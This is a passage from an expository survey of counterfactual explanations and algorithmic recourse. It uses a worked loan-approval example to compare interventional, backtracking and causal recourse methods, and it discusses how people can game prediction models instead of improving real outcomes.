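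The result is still not quite the effect of an action. If this applicant's surplus of $2,500 persisted, they would have $29,500 after a raise to $90,000, but the new distance does not account for the surplus. It also penalises a gift from a relative, because the gift breaks the usual relation between salary and balance. Mahajan and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that people can rarely change a feature independently of its causes. They give the example of rent, which cannot exceed a person's income. Where an independent change is possible, they suggest removing the arrows into that feature, as for an ordinary intervention.

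Few analysts know the full equations, so Mahajan and colleagues also tried simple rules ("age cannot fall", "more education means a higher age") and yes-or-no feedback on whether a counterfactual is feasible. With simulated feedback on the age rule, about 100 labelled examples were enough for nearly 80% of counterfactuals to satisfy it. Such rules exclude impossible changes, but they contain much less information than a causal model. For example, an applicant couldn't use either rule to work out how a Master's degree would affect their savings.

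For their main test, Mahajan and colleagues compared their methods with CEM, an earlier method that steers counterfactuals towards likely records. From the Adult dataset, they kept only low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, so that youth went with high income. A method that follows the data will then tend to make people younger to change the prediction to high income. CEM's counterfactuals satisfied the age and education constraints only about 40% of the time. CEM did about as well on simulated data about wine grapes, and scored zero on a small artificial dataset where one feature should rise with two others but a high value of that feature makes the desired prediction less likely. The new methods did better on all three datasets, which is unsurprising because they were built or trained to respect the constraints that the test scored. CEM's failures are more informative, because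 they show that a counterfactual can be a likely record and still require an impossible change, at least when the correlations in the data favour that change.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that causal models are often unknown in practice. One option is to learn the causal graph from the data. Markou and colleagues do this with the PC algorithm, which tests which features are independent of each other given other features. They then penalise counterfactuals in which unconnected features vary together or connected ones do not. They measure this by covariance, which is the same for salary with balance as for balance with salary. Reversing an arrow in the graph would therefore leave the penalty unchanged, so this part of their method, which they call a soft causal constraint, carries no information about causal direction.

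Some algorithms can infer causal direction by making further assumptions. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses DirectLiNGAM, which assumes linear effects, noise that does not follow a bell curve, and no causal loops. The paper cautions that its results show plausibility under a learned model and should not be taken as valid causal directions. In the loan example, such an algorithm could correctly find that salary affects balance, given enough records from the first population. It would wrongly reach the same conclusion from the family-wealth population's records, because it also assumes no hidden confounding.

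## Acting on features that affect one another

An applicant who learns that a balance of $30,000 would have secured the loan may well try to save another $5,000. Karimi and colleagues point out that this moves from a claim about what would have had to be different in the past to a claim about what should be different next time, and then to a recommendation about what to do. The recommendation assumes that the applicant's action will change the listed features by the listed amounts and leave every other feature unchanged, which the explanation does not show.

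### The first formulation of recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave the first formal account of advice of this kind. They define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that the person can act on. With x for the person's feature values, a for a set of changes to them, h for the model and A(x) for the changes open to this person, the problem is:

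minimise cost(a; x) over all a in A(x), subject to h(x + a) = approve

The set A(x) limits the advice to changes people can make. It can exclude changes to age, let someone gain a doctorate but not lose one, and require a whole number of credit cards. A cost function replaces distance. One of their cost functions measures how far a change would move the person within the population, and it assigns a higher cost to moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income than from the 50th to the 55th.

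For linear models, a solver can search all the permitted changes and prove that none would reverse the decision. Ustun and colleagues audited several models trained on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers and found that some of the models left people with no recourse. The reason was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, since a past default cannot be undone. They suggest recording only recent defaults.

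The weak point is the term x + a, which leaves a feature at its old value wherever a is zero. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, call this the assumption of *independently manipulable features*. They accept it for studying how a classifier behaves, but not for actions in the world. The assumption easily fails, as in an example from Ustun and colleagues' own audit. One refused customer could get credit by raising the latest card payment from $0 to $790, or by paying $515 and having two recent months with a zero balance instead of one. But a payment that clears the card may itself produce a month with a zero balance, so the customer cannot choose the payment and the number of zero-balance months separately.

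The assumption also weakens proofs that an applicant has no recourse. Suppose our loan applicant could get a raise of at most $15,000 and had no way to add to the balance directly. An audit that held the balance fixed would find no recourse, even though a $15,000 raise would be more than enough if the applicant saved 30% of it.

### From features to actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that people can turn a suggested feature change into an action only because they already have a causal model in mind. "Reduce your lines of credit" is easy to act on, since anyone can cancel a card, but it is harder to act on "increase your income", which could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or finding another job.

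In their main example, a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and an applicant could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. Suppose the model is linear, so that six months of employment is always equivalent to $5,000 of income. Someone who waits three months and then gets a $2,500 raise will qualify, although both changes are smaller than those in the explanation. Someone who leaves a job of two years for a better-paid one loses 24 months of employment, equivalent to $20,000 of income, and would need to earn $25,000 more to qualify. An applicant who made that move for an extra $5,000 would have followed the advice but ended up further from approval.

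The applicant may not know that length of employment counts. Explanations usually list only the features that should change, so a lender might tell her to raise her income and reduce her debt without adding that she should stay in her job. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own lists of suggested changes, and propose either adding the features that must not change or recommending slightly larger changes as a buffer. A buffer helps against small side effects, but it would have to be very large to cover the loss of two years' employment.

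Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and in practice they give no more than four. Under the official guidance, a lender can list "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. This gives the applicant even less to act on than a counterfactual explanation does.

Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who made the changes would get the loan even if the lender had since revised its model. A promise that mentioned only income would also protect the applicant who changed jobs, but the lender would then have to approve someone its model would refuse even without any revision.

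### The effect of a raise in three steps

To find out what an action would do for a particular person, we need a structural counterfactual. Pearl's method computes it in three steps. For the loan applicant, a raise of $10,000 works out as follows:

1. *Abduction*: infer the background factors from what we know about the person. The salary equation gives U₁ = $75,000, and the savings equation gives U₂ = $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
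2. *Action*: replace the equation for the feature acted on. The salary's line becomes "salary := 85,000", while the savings equation and the $2,500 stay as they were.
3. *Prediction*: recompute everything downstream. The balance is now 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The lender's sum is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, exactly enough for approval. The raise in the counterfactual explanation was $25,000, two and a half times as large, because it was calculated as if each extra dollar of salary added only one dollar to the sum. In this population, an extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to savings, which the lender multiplies by five, so the sum rises by $1 + 5 × $0.30 = $2.50.

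When background factors simply add to the rest of an equation, as they do here, Karimi and colleagues combine the steps into one rule. A feature that nobody acts on has the new value

old value + f(new values of its causes) − f(old values of its causes)

where f is the known part of its equation. For the balance, this gives $25,000 + 0.3 × ($85,000 − $75,000) = $28,000. The unknown U₂ has cancelled out. The method also works for other kinds of equation, provided that the observed features determine the background factors uniquely. It needs the correct equations and no hidden confounding, and lenders rarely know either.

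The first step also carries this applicant's background factors over to the next application. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, question this with the example of a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability is the same, but their stress and sleep may have changed. The applicant's extra $2,500 could likewise come from a lasting habit of thrift or from one lucky year. If the extra is gone by the next application, an applicant earning $85,000 would have a balance of $25,500. The sum would be $212,500, and the lender would refuse again. The applicant would then need a salary of $90,000 to be approved.

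### When an explanation is safe to follow

If a person acts on exactly the features that an explanation changes and sets each one to the suggested value, other features may change too. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, the person ends up with the suggested set of feature values, and so with the favourable decision, if and only if none of the features acted on has a *descendant*, which is another feature that it affects directly or through others.

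The proof follows the arrows in the causal graph. If nothing lies downstream of the features acted on, every other feature keeps the same causes and background factors, so its value stays the same. Otherwise, at least one cause of a downstream feature has changed, so its value will normally change too, and the person ends up with a set of feature values that nobody has checked against the model. The words "in general" exclude special cases, such as an equation whose output happens to be constant over the relevant range.

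In the loan example, the theorem guarantees that the deposit of $5,000 will work, because the balance affects no other feature. It does not guarantee that the raise to $100,000 will work. The raise would in fact work, since it also brings the balance to $32,500 and the lender's sum to $262,500, but it is $15,000 more than the applicant needs. Advice without the guarantee may therefore still work, but we cannot determine from the explanation alone whether it will.

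Overshooting is harmless here because a higher balance always helps. Barocas and colleagues warn that this is not true of every model. A lender's model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who went past the suggested value could lose the approval.

An applicant could make the explanation exactly right by also acting on the descendants, which here means taking the $25,000 raise and spending the extra $7,500 that would otherwise go into savings. Karimi and colleagues object that holding a feature still can take effort too, and that the earlier formulation counts effort only for the features that change. In this case the effort would also be pointless. Another option is to recommend changes only to features without descendants. This is safe but restrictive, because it would allow a recommendation to change the balance but not one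 to take a second job.

### A raise that doesn't help

In the loan example the downstream effect works in the applicant's favour. Plečko and colleagues describe a case in which it works against the applicant. A lender grants a cash loan if a person's income exceeds their spending by at least 1, in standardised units. Spending depends on income:

spending := α × income + background factors

The number α is how much spending rises when income rises by one unit. A person with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 has a gap of only 0.5, so the lender refuses. An analyst who treats the features as independent would recommend raising income by 0.5. But a raise of δ also increases spending by αδ, so the gap grows by only (1 − α)δ. To close it, the person needs

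(1 − α)δ ≥ 0.5, and therefore δ ≥ 0.5 / (1 − α)

as long as α is below 1. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough. (The constraint printed in the paper has a minus sign where spending should go up, but the solution given there is correct.)

| Extra spending per unit of income (α) | Gap after the recommended raise of 0.5 | Raise actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 5 |
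| 1 | 0.50 | none is enough |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | none is enough |

The recommendation is right only in the first row. In the last row, the raise leaves the person further from approval. They could still get the loan by earning 0.5 more *and* keeping their spending where it is, but Plečko and colleagues assume that the person can change only their income. For someone whose spending follows their income, keeping spending fixed would be the difficult part.

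Both loan examples use a linear model, where a feature's *total effect* on the score is its own weight plus the weight of each descendant multiplied by the feature's causal effect on that descendant. The total effect is 2.5 for salary in the first example and 1 − α for income in the second. A counterfactual explanation that changes one feature uses only that feature's own weight, which is 1 in both examples. The change it recommends is too large when the total effect is greater than the feature's own weight, and too small when the total effect is smaller but still positive. If the total effect is zero or negative, raising the feature does not raise the score.

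Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, apply this idea to choosing which action to recommend. A matrix computed from the causal graph converts each action into the full set of feature changes that follow from it. With a quadratic cost that treats each feature separately, the best action changes each feature in proportion to its total effect divided by its cost. They mainly study what happens when a lender retrains its model on people who have followed such advice, including whether those people have become better at repaying.

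Ignoring downstream effects can also mislead an audit that compares groups. Suppose two applicants both have a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, but one belongs to a group that saves 30% of any raise and the other to a group that saves 10%, perhaps because its members pay higher rents. The first needs a raise of $10,000 to be approved and the second needs about $16,700, but a distance measure that ignores the added savings puts both $25,000 of salary away from approval. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore argue that such an audit should use a causal model to measure how hard different groups must work for a favourable decision.

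### Searching over actions

Karimi and colleagues' remedy is to stop searching for the nearest favourable feature values and to search for the cheapest action instead. With A now standing for an action and x_A for the structural counterfactual that results from it, the problem becomes:

minimise cost(A; x) over all feasible A, subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

They call this recourse through minimal interventions. Each candidate action goes through the three steps before the model makes a prediction. Only what the person does counts toward the total being minimized, so the $3,000 that follows from a raise adds nothing to it. Beretta also recommends searching over actions, because it is hard to work backwards from desired feature values to the actions that would produce them.

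An action found in this way never takes more effort than an explanation-based action that also works, because the search includes the explanation-based action among its candidates. This depends on having the right causal model and a sensible measure of effort. In the loan example, Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of the feature and find that the $5,000 deposit takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise. In plain dollars the deposit is half as large, and an applicant whose relative would give them the money would find it easier than getting the raise.

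They tested the method on part of the German credit dataset, a standard set of loan records, using four features. The graph has arrows from sex and age to the amount of credit, and from the amount to the repayment period. The model rated one customer as risky, a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual explanation changed only his age, to 38. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this takes 42% less effort than waiting six years.

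For 50 people who had received an unfavourable decision, actions based on counterfactual explanations required on average 39% (±24) more effort than minimal interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% (±8) more when it was a decision tree.

These figures show how much effort the causal method can save *if* the causal model is right. Karimi and colleagues assumed the graph and fitted its equations to the data by linear regression, and no customer acted on the advice. The figures also leave out the more serious problem of advice that fails. In the assumed graph, age affects the amount of credit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that waiting until 38 would work. A count of how many explanation-based actions failed under the fitted equations would have been useful.

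The search is also slow because, as Majumdar and Valera (2024) note in *CARMA*, it has to choose which features to act on and what values to give them, and it has to start again for every applicant. Ten features that people can act on give 1,023 possible combinations, even before any values are chosen. Majumdar and Valera instead train a neural network that immediately outputs a recommended action for each new applicant. In their tests, the network came close to the results of a search that had perfect causal knowledge, though someone still has to supply the causal graph.

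Ustun's group has since moved beyond independent features as well. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) replace x + a with x + a + ε, where ε stands for the downstream effects of the action. In their lending example, a person deposits money in a checking account, and the savings balance then changes by an amount drawn from a distribution the analyst specifies. They sample many permitted actions together with their effects and estimate how often the model gives the desired prediction, rather than searching for the easiest action. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the possibilities being sampled lead to approval, an auditor needs at least 299 samples, none of them successful. This result is weaker than the earlier proof that no permitted change works, but the method applies to any model and allows for side effects. Analysts who disagree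 about those side effects can run the test under each set of assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes.

### What people can act on, and how

If features are independent, the only way to change one is to act on it directly, so a feature that nobody can act on cannot change. For features that affect one another, Karimi and colleagues distinguish three kinds. People can act directly on an *actionable* feature, such as a bank balance. A credit score is changeable but not actionable, because people can move it only indirectly, and an immutable feature, such as race, cannot change at all.

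If a credit score were treated as immutable, the search would miss every action that works by improving it, but treating the score as actionable would produce the useless advice to have a better one. In the German credit test, the repayment period was changeable but not actionable, so it could fall from 24 months to 22 without being part of the recommendation.

People also differ in which features they can act on. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) studies these personal limits within a causal framework, on the grounds that assuming that features are independent leads to worse advice. Some actions must also come after others. A patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medicine has controlled their blood pressure, and a single set of target values does not show that order.

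The form of the action matters too. The interventions described so far are *hard*, because they cut a feature off from its usual causes. An *additive* intervention adds something to the feature and leaves its causes in place. For a deposit alone, the two come to the same thing, because the salary has not changed. They differ when the applicant does two things at once. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of $5,000 and a gift of $2,500:

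- If the gift is additive, the applicant also saves $1,500 of the raise. The balance is $29,000, the lender's sum is $80,000 + 5 × $29,000 = $225,000, and the lender approves.
- If the intervention is hard, it fixes the balance at $27,500, as though the applicant had stopped saving from the raise. The sum is $217,500, and the lender refuses.

The additive version describes a gift better, since people who receive money from a relative generally keep saving. Karimi and colleagues mention insulin as a case where only the additive kind is possible, because an injection adds to the insulin in the blood but cannot switch off the body's own regulation of it. A farmer who moves a rice paddy uphill, where the air is cooler, can either accept the lower temperature or build a heated greenhouse, which is a hard intervention on temperature. Someone who understands the situation has to decide which kind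 of intervention an action is before the search begins, because the mathematics does not determine it.

Both kinds still assume that each action targets one feature. Changing jobs does not fit this assumption, because it raises income and resets length of employment at the same time. Income does not cause the shorter employment, so a correct causal graph need not have an arrow from one to the other. If income has no descendants in that graph, the theorem would appear to guarantee the advice to earn $5,000 more. The guarantee would hold for a raise that changed nothing else, but not for a new job. Karimi and colleagues recognise such actions and leave them for later work. For now, whoever gives the advice has to name the action itself ("ask for a raise", "change jobs") and list every feature it changes directly before using the graph to work out what follows.

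## Counterfactuals that trace a change back to its causes

Someone who hears that the applicant might have had $30,000 in the bank could reasonably reply, "Then they'd probably be earning more." The reply makes sense if the speaker is imagining that the applicant's life had gone a little differently. People would still save 30% of their salary, so higher pay would be the most likely source of the larger balance. The reply would be wrong if the extra money came from a deposit, because a deposit leaves the salary at $75,000.

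An *interventional* counterfactual breaks one causal law, here the savings equation, to make its if-clause true, and leaves the background factors unchanged. A *backtracking* counterfactual keeps every law and changes the background factors instead, so the causes of the balance can differ as well as its effects. Both start from a structural causal model, so a counterfactual can be causal without being interventional.

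### Why Lewis set backtracking aside, and why it came back

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow (2021) imagines two people talking on the roof of a tall building with no safety net below. One says that the other would die if they jumped. The other replies that they have no death wish, so if they jumped there would be a net and they would live. Neither seems wrong. The first speaker holds the situation fixed and adds a jump, while the second reasons back from the jump to what would have led to it.

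David Lewis drew this distinction in 1979 and treated the first speaker's reading as the standard one. On his account, the past stays as it was and a "small miracle", a local breach of natural law, brings about the jump. Elga explains in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis wanted later events to depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. Backtracking makes the past depend on the present, so Lewis excluded it from the standard reading. Pearl's interventions likewise leave the causes of the changed variable unchanged.

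Elga argues that Lewis's analysis often fails to produce this asymmetry because of how irreversible physical processes behave. Determinism also poses a problem. If the laws and the initial conditions fix everything that happens, any departure from actual events requires either a broken law or different initial conditions, and several philosophers now prefer the second. Gallow looks for an account that needs neither. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that backtracking can also appear within Lewis's own framework of closest worlds, once the background is allowed to vary.

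Evidence about how people reason also helped revive the idea. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) cites experiments in which people backtracked more when asked about a counterfactual's causes, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. It also cites the philosopher Julian Reiss, who holds that historians' counterfactuals are backtracking ones.

### The backtracking conditional

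Von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the first general definition of backtracking counterfactuals for structural causal models. They had to add something to the model, because the if-clause alone does not settle what else would be different. With stars for the counterfactual values, a balance of $30,000 requires only that

0.3 × U₁* + U₂* = $30,000

A salary of $75,000 with $7,500 from other sources satisfies this, as does a salary of $91,667 with the current $2,500. There are infinitely many other solutions.

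The addition is a *backtracking conditional*, written P_B(u* | u). For each set of actual background factors u, it gives a probability to every alternative set u*, usually a higher one the closer u* is to u. The computation resembles the three steps for a structural counterfactual, but it never replaces an equation:

1. *Cross-world abduction*: weight every pair (u, u*) by P(u) × P_B(u* | u), and keep only the pairs in which u produces the observed facts and u* makes the if-clause true.
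2. *Marginalisation*: add up over u, which leaves a distribution over u* alone.
3. *Prediction*: put u* into the unchanged equations.

The applicant's salary and balance fix u exactly, at $75,000 and $2,500. Suppose the backtracking conditional is a normal distribution centred on these values, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The most likely u* is then the one that minimises

(U₁* − 75,000)² / s₁² + (U₂* − 2,500)² / s₂²

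among those that give a balance of $30,000. Solving this gives

salary* = 75,000 + 5,000 × 0.3 s₁² / (0.3² s₁² + s₂²)

If we measure each change against its standard deviation in the population, s₁ is about $31,600 and s₂ is $2,500. The salary is then about $90,600, and U₂ rises by only $325, because a $15,600 change in salary is about half a standard deviation, whereas raising U₂ by the whole $5,000 would take two standard deviations.

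The full answer is a distribution centred around $90,600. Its standard deviation is about $8,100 if the backtracking conditional is as wide as the population distribution. A narrower conditional with the same proportions would reduce the standard deviation without moving the centre.

### Why the regression slope reappears

The salary rises by exactly the amount that the earlier regression associates with an extra $5,000 in the bank. Differences in salary account for 93.5% of the variance in balances in this population. When background changes are measured against their usual spread, salary accounts for the same share of this applicant's extra $5,000, or $4,675. Saving that much takes about $15,600 in additional salary.

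The two calculations give the same change in income but different final incomes. People with a $30,000 balance earn $100,000 on average, while the backtracking calculation gives $90,600 for this applicant. The applicant now earns about $9,400 less than is typical for their balance, and the backtracking calculation preserves that difference.

Other ways of measuring closeness give other salaries:

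| What counts as a small change in the background factors | Salary, had the balance been $30,000 |
|---|---|
| Only U₂ may change | $75,000 |
| Squared changes in plain dollars | $76,400 |
| Squared changes relative to the usual spread | $90,600 |
| Only U₁ may change | $91,700 |
| Any values, weighted only by how common they are | $100,000 on average |

The last row uses an extreme option that von Kügelgen and colleagues mention, which ignores what actually happened to this applicant. The first row gives the same salary as an intervention.

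The two rows that let only one factor change are examples of an approach developed by de Aguas and Jullum (2026) in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*. They find unrestricted backtracking too permissive because it can change background factors unrelated to the if-clause, so they ask the analyst to list the factors that may vary. Features outside the list can still change as a consequence. In a test on the Adult census data, they let only the background factor for education vary. Working hours also rose in about 77% of the counterfactuals that reached a prediction of high income, because education affects hours in their model.

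Sometimes a backtracking question has no answer. In a standard example, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two riflemen fire. If one rifleman had not fired, backtracking implies that the court gave no order and the prisoner is alive, whereas under an intervention the other rifleman still kills him. But there is no backtracking answer to what would have happened if only one rifleman had fired, because the model's laws make both follow the signal, and one could fire without the other only if a law were broken.

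### Backtracking from the decision

The if-clause can also be about the model's prediction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose treating the lender's rule as one more law and asking which feature values would most likely have led to approval. For the refused applicant, if background changes are again measured against their usual spread, the most likely values are a salary of $84,756 and a balance of $28,049, which bring the lender's sum to exactly $225,000.

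The usual counterfactual explanation only changes an entry in the applicant's record, so it neither intervenes on the applicant's finances nor backtracks. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking is a promising alternative when the aim is to understand or contest a decision, but they accept that recourse needs interventions.

*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) made the computation practical for images. The method trains a neural network for each equation in a known causal graph. These networks can run backwards, at least approximately, to recover the background factors from an observation. A search then finds the background factors closest to the recovered ones that make the if-clause true. The method can explain changes in real attributes as well as in a model's prediction. If the only equations are one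 that generates the features and one that gives the prediction, the method reduces to the search of Wachter and colleagues, with distance measured in background factors.

One of their tests used handwritten digits whose brightness depends on the thickness of the strokes. When they asked what a digit would have looked like had it been brighter, backtracking made it thicker too. An intervention left the thickness unchanged and produced bright, thin digits unlike those in the data. When they asked about thickness, which has no causes in the model, the two methods gave the same answer. Reversing the causal graph's arrow between thickness and brightness changed the backtracking answers, so the method depends on a correct graph.

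On photographs of celebrities, Kladny and colleagues compared five methods over 500 counterfactuals about age, gender, beard and baldness. Their method scored best on only one of three measures, the amount of change in the background factors:

| Method | Squared change in background factors | Squared change in attributes | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep backtracking | 0.498 | 0.611 | 0.301 |
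| Deep backtracking, wrong graph | 0.504 | 0.690 | 0.311 |
| Intervention | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.374 |
| Non-causal search over images | 1.286 | 0.852 | 0.153 |
| Non-causal search over attributes | 2.304 | 1.778 | 0.984 |

Lower is better in every column. Deep backtracking minimises something close to the first column's score, so its lead there is weak evidence. It also barely beats the version with the wrong graph in that column, which suggests that this score hardly tests whether the graph is right. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check such counterfactuals against a correct answer, because none exists.

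### Combining two distances

Deep backtracking may find background factors close to the person's own but feature values a long way off. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore add the two distances together. Their method, BRACE, solves

minimise d_X(x, x*) + λ d_U(u, u*), subject to h(x*) = approve

Here d_X compares the features, d_U compares the background factors, and λ is the weight on d_U. With λ = 0 the method gives an ordinary counterfactual explanation, and as λ grows its answers approach those of deep backtracking.

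They also prove that the interventional answer is always one of the backtracking answers if the features uniquely determine the background factors. In the loan example, the interventional answer is a salary of $75,000 and $7,500 from other sources. The theorem does not guarantee that a search will return this answer, and the search with the usual-spread distance returned a different one.

Fatemi and colleagues tested BRACE on the German credit data with the same causal graph that Karimi and colleagues had used. They report results for two people. One is a 24-year-old woman whom the model rated as high-risk, and each method changed her record to reverse that rating:

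| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Loan divided by months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual record | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Ordinary explanation, and cheapest intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Deep backtracking | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE is more actionable because it raises her monthly payment less than the ordinary explanation does. They do not give the monthly payment for deep backtracking, which is lower than her current payment. Deep backtracking therefore does best by their measure, although it also makes her three years older and cuts the loan by more than a third.

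They also prove that, in linear models, BRACE can find feature values at least as close to the person's own as those found by causal recourse, for the same amount of background change. But their proof measures an action by the total change in the features. Karimi and colleagues count only what the person does, so the theorem does not show that BRACE's suggestions take less effort.

### Explaining the past and choosing an action

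Backtracking describes situations that the existing laws could have produced, while interventions do not always do so. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, checked this in three simulated models. The unchanged laws could have produced all of the interventional outcomes in one model, 88% in another and none in the third. The difference matters to a person who wants to know how their case could have turned out differently without anyone stepping in. Backtracking may also help with features such as race, where some researchers doubt that an intervention is meaningful.

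The same property makes backtracking unreliable for predicting what an action would do. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give identical backtracking counterfactuals if every set of background factors produces the same feature values in both. This result applies to the earlier population in which family wealth determined salaries and supplied savings, because wealth takes the place of U₁ in the calculation. "Had the salary been $85,000, the balance would have been $28,000" is therefore true in both populations when we backtrack, but an actual raise to $85,000 would produce that balance only where salary affects savings.

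In this linear example, with the usual-spread distance, the answers stay the same even if the balance affects the salary, because the distance depends only on how salary and balance vary together in the records. An analyst could therefore calculate the $90,600 without knowing what causes what. This is convenient for a diagnosis, but the result can't be used to predict the effect of a deposit. The digits experiment shows that causal direction can matter when the equations are not linear.

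The choice of distance is a problem even for diagnosis, because the records don't determine which distance to use. To measure how much this choice matters, De Aguas and Jullum asked how often a counterfactual that turned an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one would include at least a bachelor's degree. They then dropped the assumption that links each person's actual background to a counterfactual one, and kept only the separate distributions of actual and counterfactual cases. In 16 of 18 set-ups, the answer could then be anything from 0% to 100%. They recommend varying the assumption and reporting how the results change. Liu and colleagues instead choose the smallest total shift in the background factors, but describe that as a modelling choice too.

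A backtracking explanation can still give a person usable target values. De Aguas and Jullum point out that it can be read as recourse only if the person can act on all the listed features together. Our applicant would get the loan with a salary of $84,756 and a balance of $28,049, however they reached those figures, because the lender's rule uses only salary and balance. But the explanation does not show whether a raise of about $9,800 would produce most of the extra balance, or whether the applicant would also need to deposit about $3,000.

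## Features that predict an outcome without causing it

A deposit or a raise can get the refused applicant the loan, but the lender approves loans because it expects repayment. A deposit borrowed from a relative would change only the prediction, while a raise would probably also help the applicant repay. Distinguishing these actions requires adding repayment, the outcome Y, to the causal graph, with arrows from the features that affect it.

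### Causes, effects and shared causes

A feature can predict an outcome because it causes the outcome, because it is an effect of the outcome, or because the two share a cause. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) illustrates this with PhD admissions, where a committee wants to predict applicants' research ability. Mathematics courses are a cause because they help to build that ability. Recommendation letters and early publications are effects of it. Scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admission, share a cause with research ability, because studying mathematics improves both. Practising GRE questions alone raises the score without improving research ability.

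Loans differ from this example because repayment happens after the application, so nothing on the form can be an effect of it. A clean record of card payments may look like an effect of repayment, but it more likely shares a cause with it, such as being careful with money. A feature can be an effect of the outcome only if the outcome already exists when the model makes its prediction, as an infection or a skill does.

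A model trained for accuracy will use all three kinds of feature. Effects of the outcome are often especially useful because they carry information about background factors that the recorded causes don't capture. Yan and colleagues point out that the average squared error of a model using only causes cannot fall below the variance of those background factors, but that adding effects can bring it lower.

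König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give an example with deliberately extreme numbers. A hospital screens visitors who have no recent Covid test. Half of them are vaccinated. Of the vaccinated, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Infected people have symptoms and healthy people do not, except in 5% of cases. The hospital would be right about 91% of visitors if it judged by vaccination alone and 95% if it judged by symptoms alone, so the effect (symptoms) predicts infection better than the cause (vaccination). A logistic regression trained on both features admitted everyone without symptoms and turned away everyone with them, vaccinated or not.

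A visitor with symptoms can get in by taking cough drops, which in this example remove the symptoms completely. This intervention removes the arrow from infection to symptoms, so it changes the prediction but not the infection. Before anyone took cough drops, 95% of the visitors the model turned away were infected, so it was right about them. If all those visitors take cough drops and come back, the model admits them all and is right only about the 5% who were healthy.

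The minimal interventions of Karimi and colleagues, often called *causal recourse*, have the same problem because they are still chosen to change the prediction. In the example, removing the symptoms with cough drops takes 0.1 units of effort and vaccination takes 0.5, so causal recourse recommends the cough drops.

### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, gave a formal definition of the difference between these two kinds of action. They assume that a person with features x responds to a scoring rule f by choosing the action a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the new score minus the cost of the action. The improvement that the rule brings about is then

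I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. The first average uses structural counterfactuals because each person responds from their own starting point.

This definition suits someone designing a rule for a whole population, but it is coarse. A rule that leads a few people to study hard and many to cheat can have a positive I(f), and a rule that nobody responds to counts as encouraging gaming. König and colleagues define gaming as getting a favourable prediction without a favourable outcome, which is more helpful for advising one person.

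The same action can be gaming or improvement, depending on the direction of causation. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who makes extra contributions is improving if contributing teaches people to program, but is gaming the company's model if skilled programmers simply contribute more. Intuition is an unreliable guide to such questions. Miller and colleagues cite evidence, for instance, that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, although it sounds plausible that it would.

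They also prove that designing rules for improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose someone had a procedure that always found a rule that encourages improvement if there was one, and reported failure if there was not. Take two variables, A and B, that are linked by an arrow of unknown direction. Give the procedure B as the outcome, and costs that let people change A for free but make every other change too expensive. If A affects B, some rule will improve B and the procedure will find one. If B affects A, changing A does nothing to B and the procedure must report failure. Either way, the answer reveals the direction of the arrow, and one run for each link would reveal all of them. Records alone generally can't do this, as the three populations with identical salaries and balances showed, so the procedure would have to get causal knowledge from somewhere else. (The proof assumes that some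 change to a cause would improve its effect on average, which is true of many common models.)

A tempting shortcut is to build models only from causes and treat any use of effects as an invitation to game. This is too strict. Yan and colleagues consider a chain in which a cause affects the outcome and the outcome affects a third feature, with

effect := α × outcome + background factors

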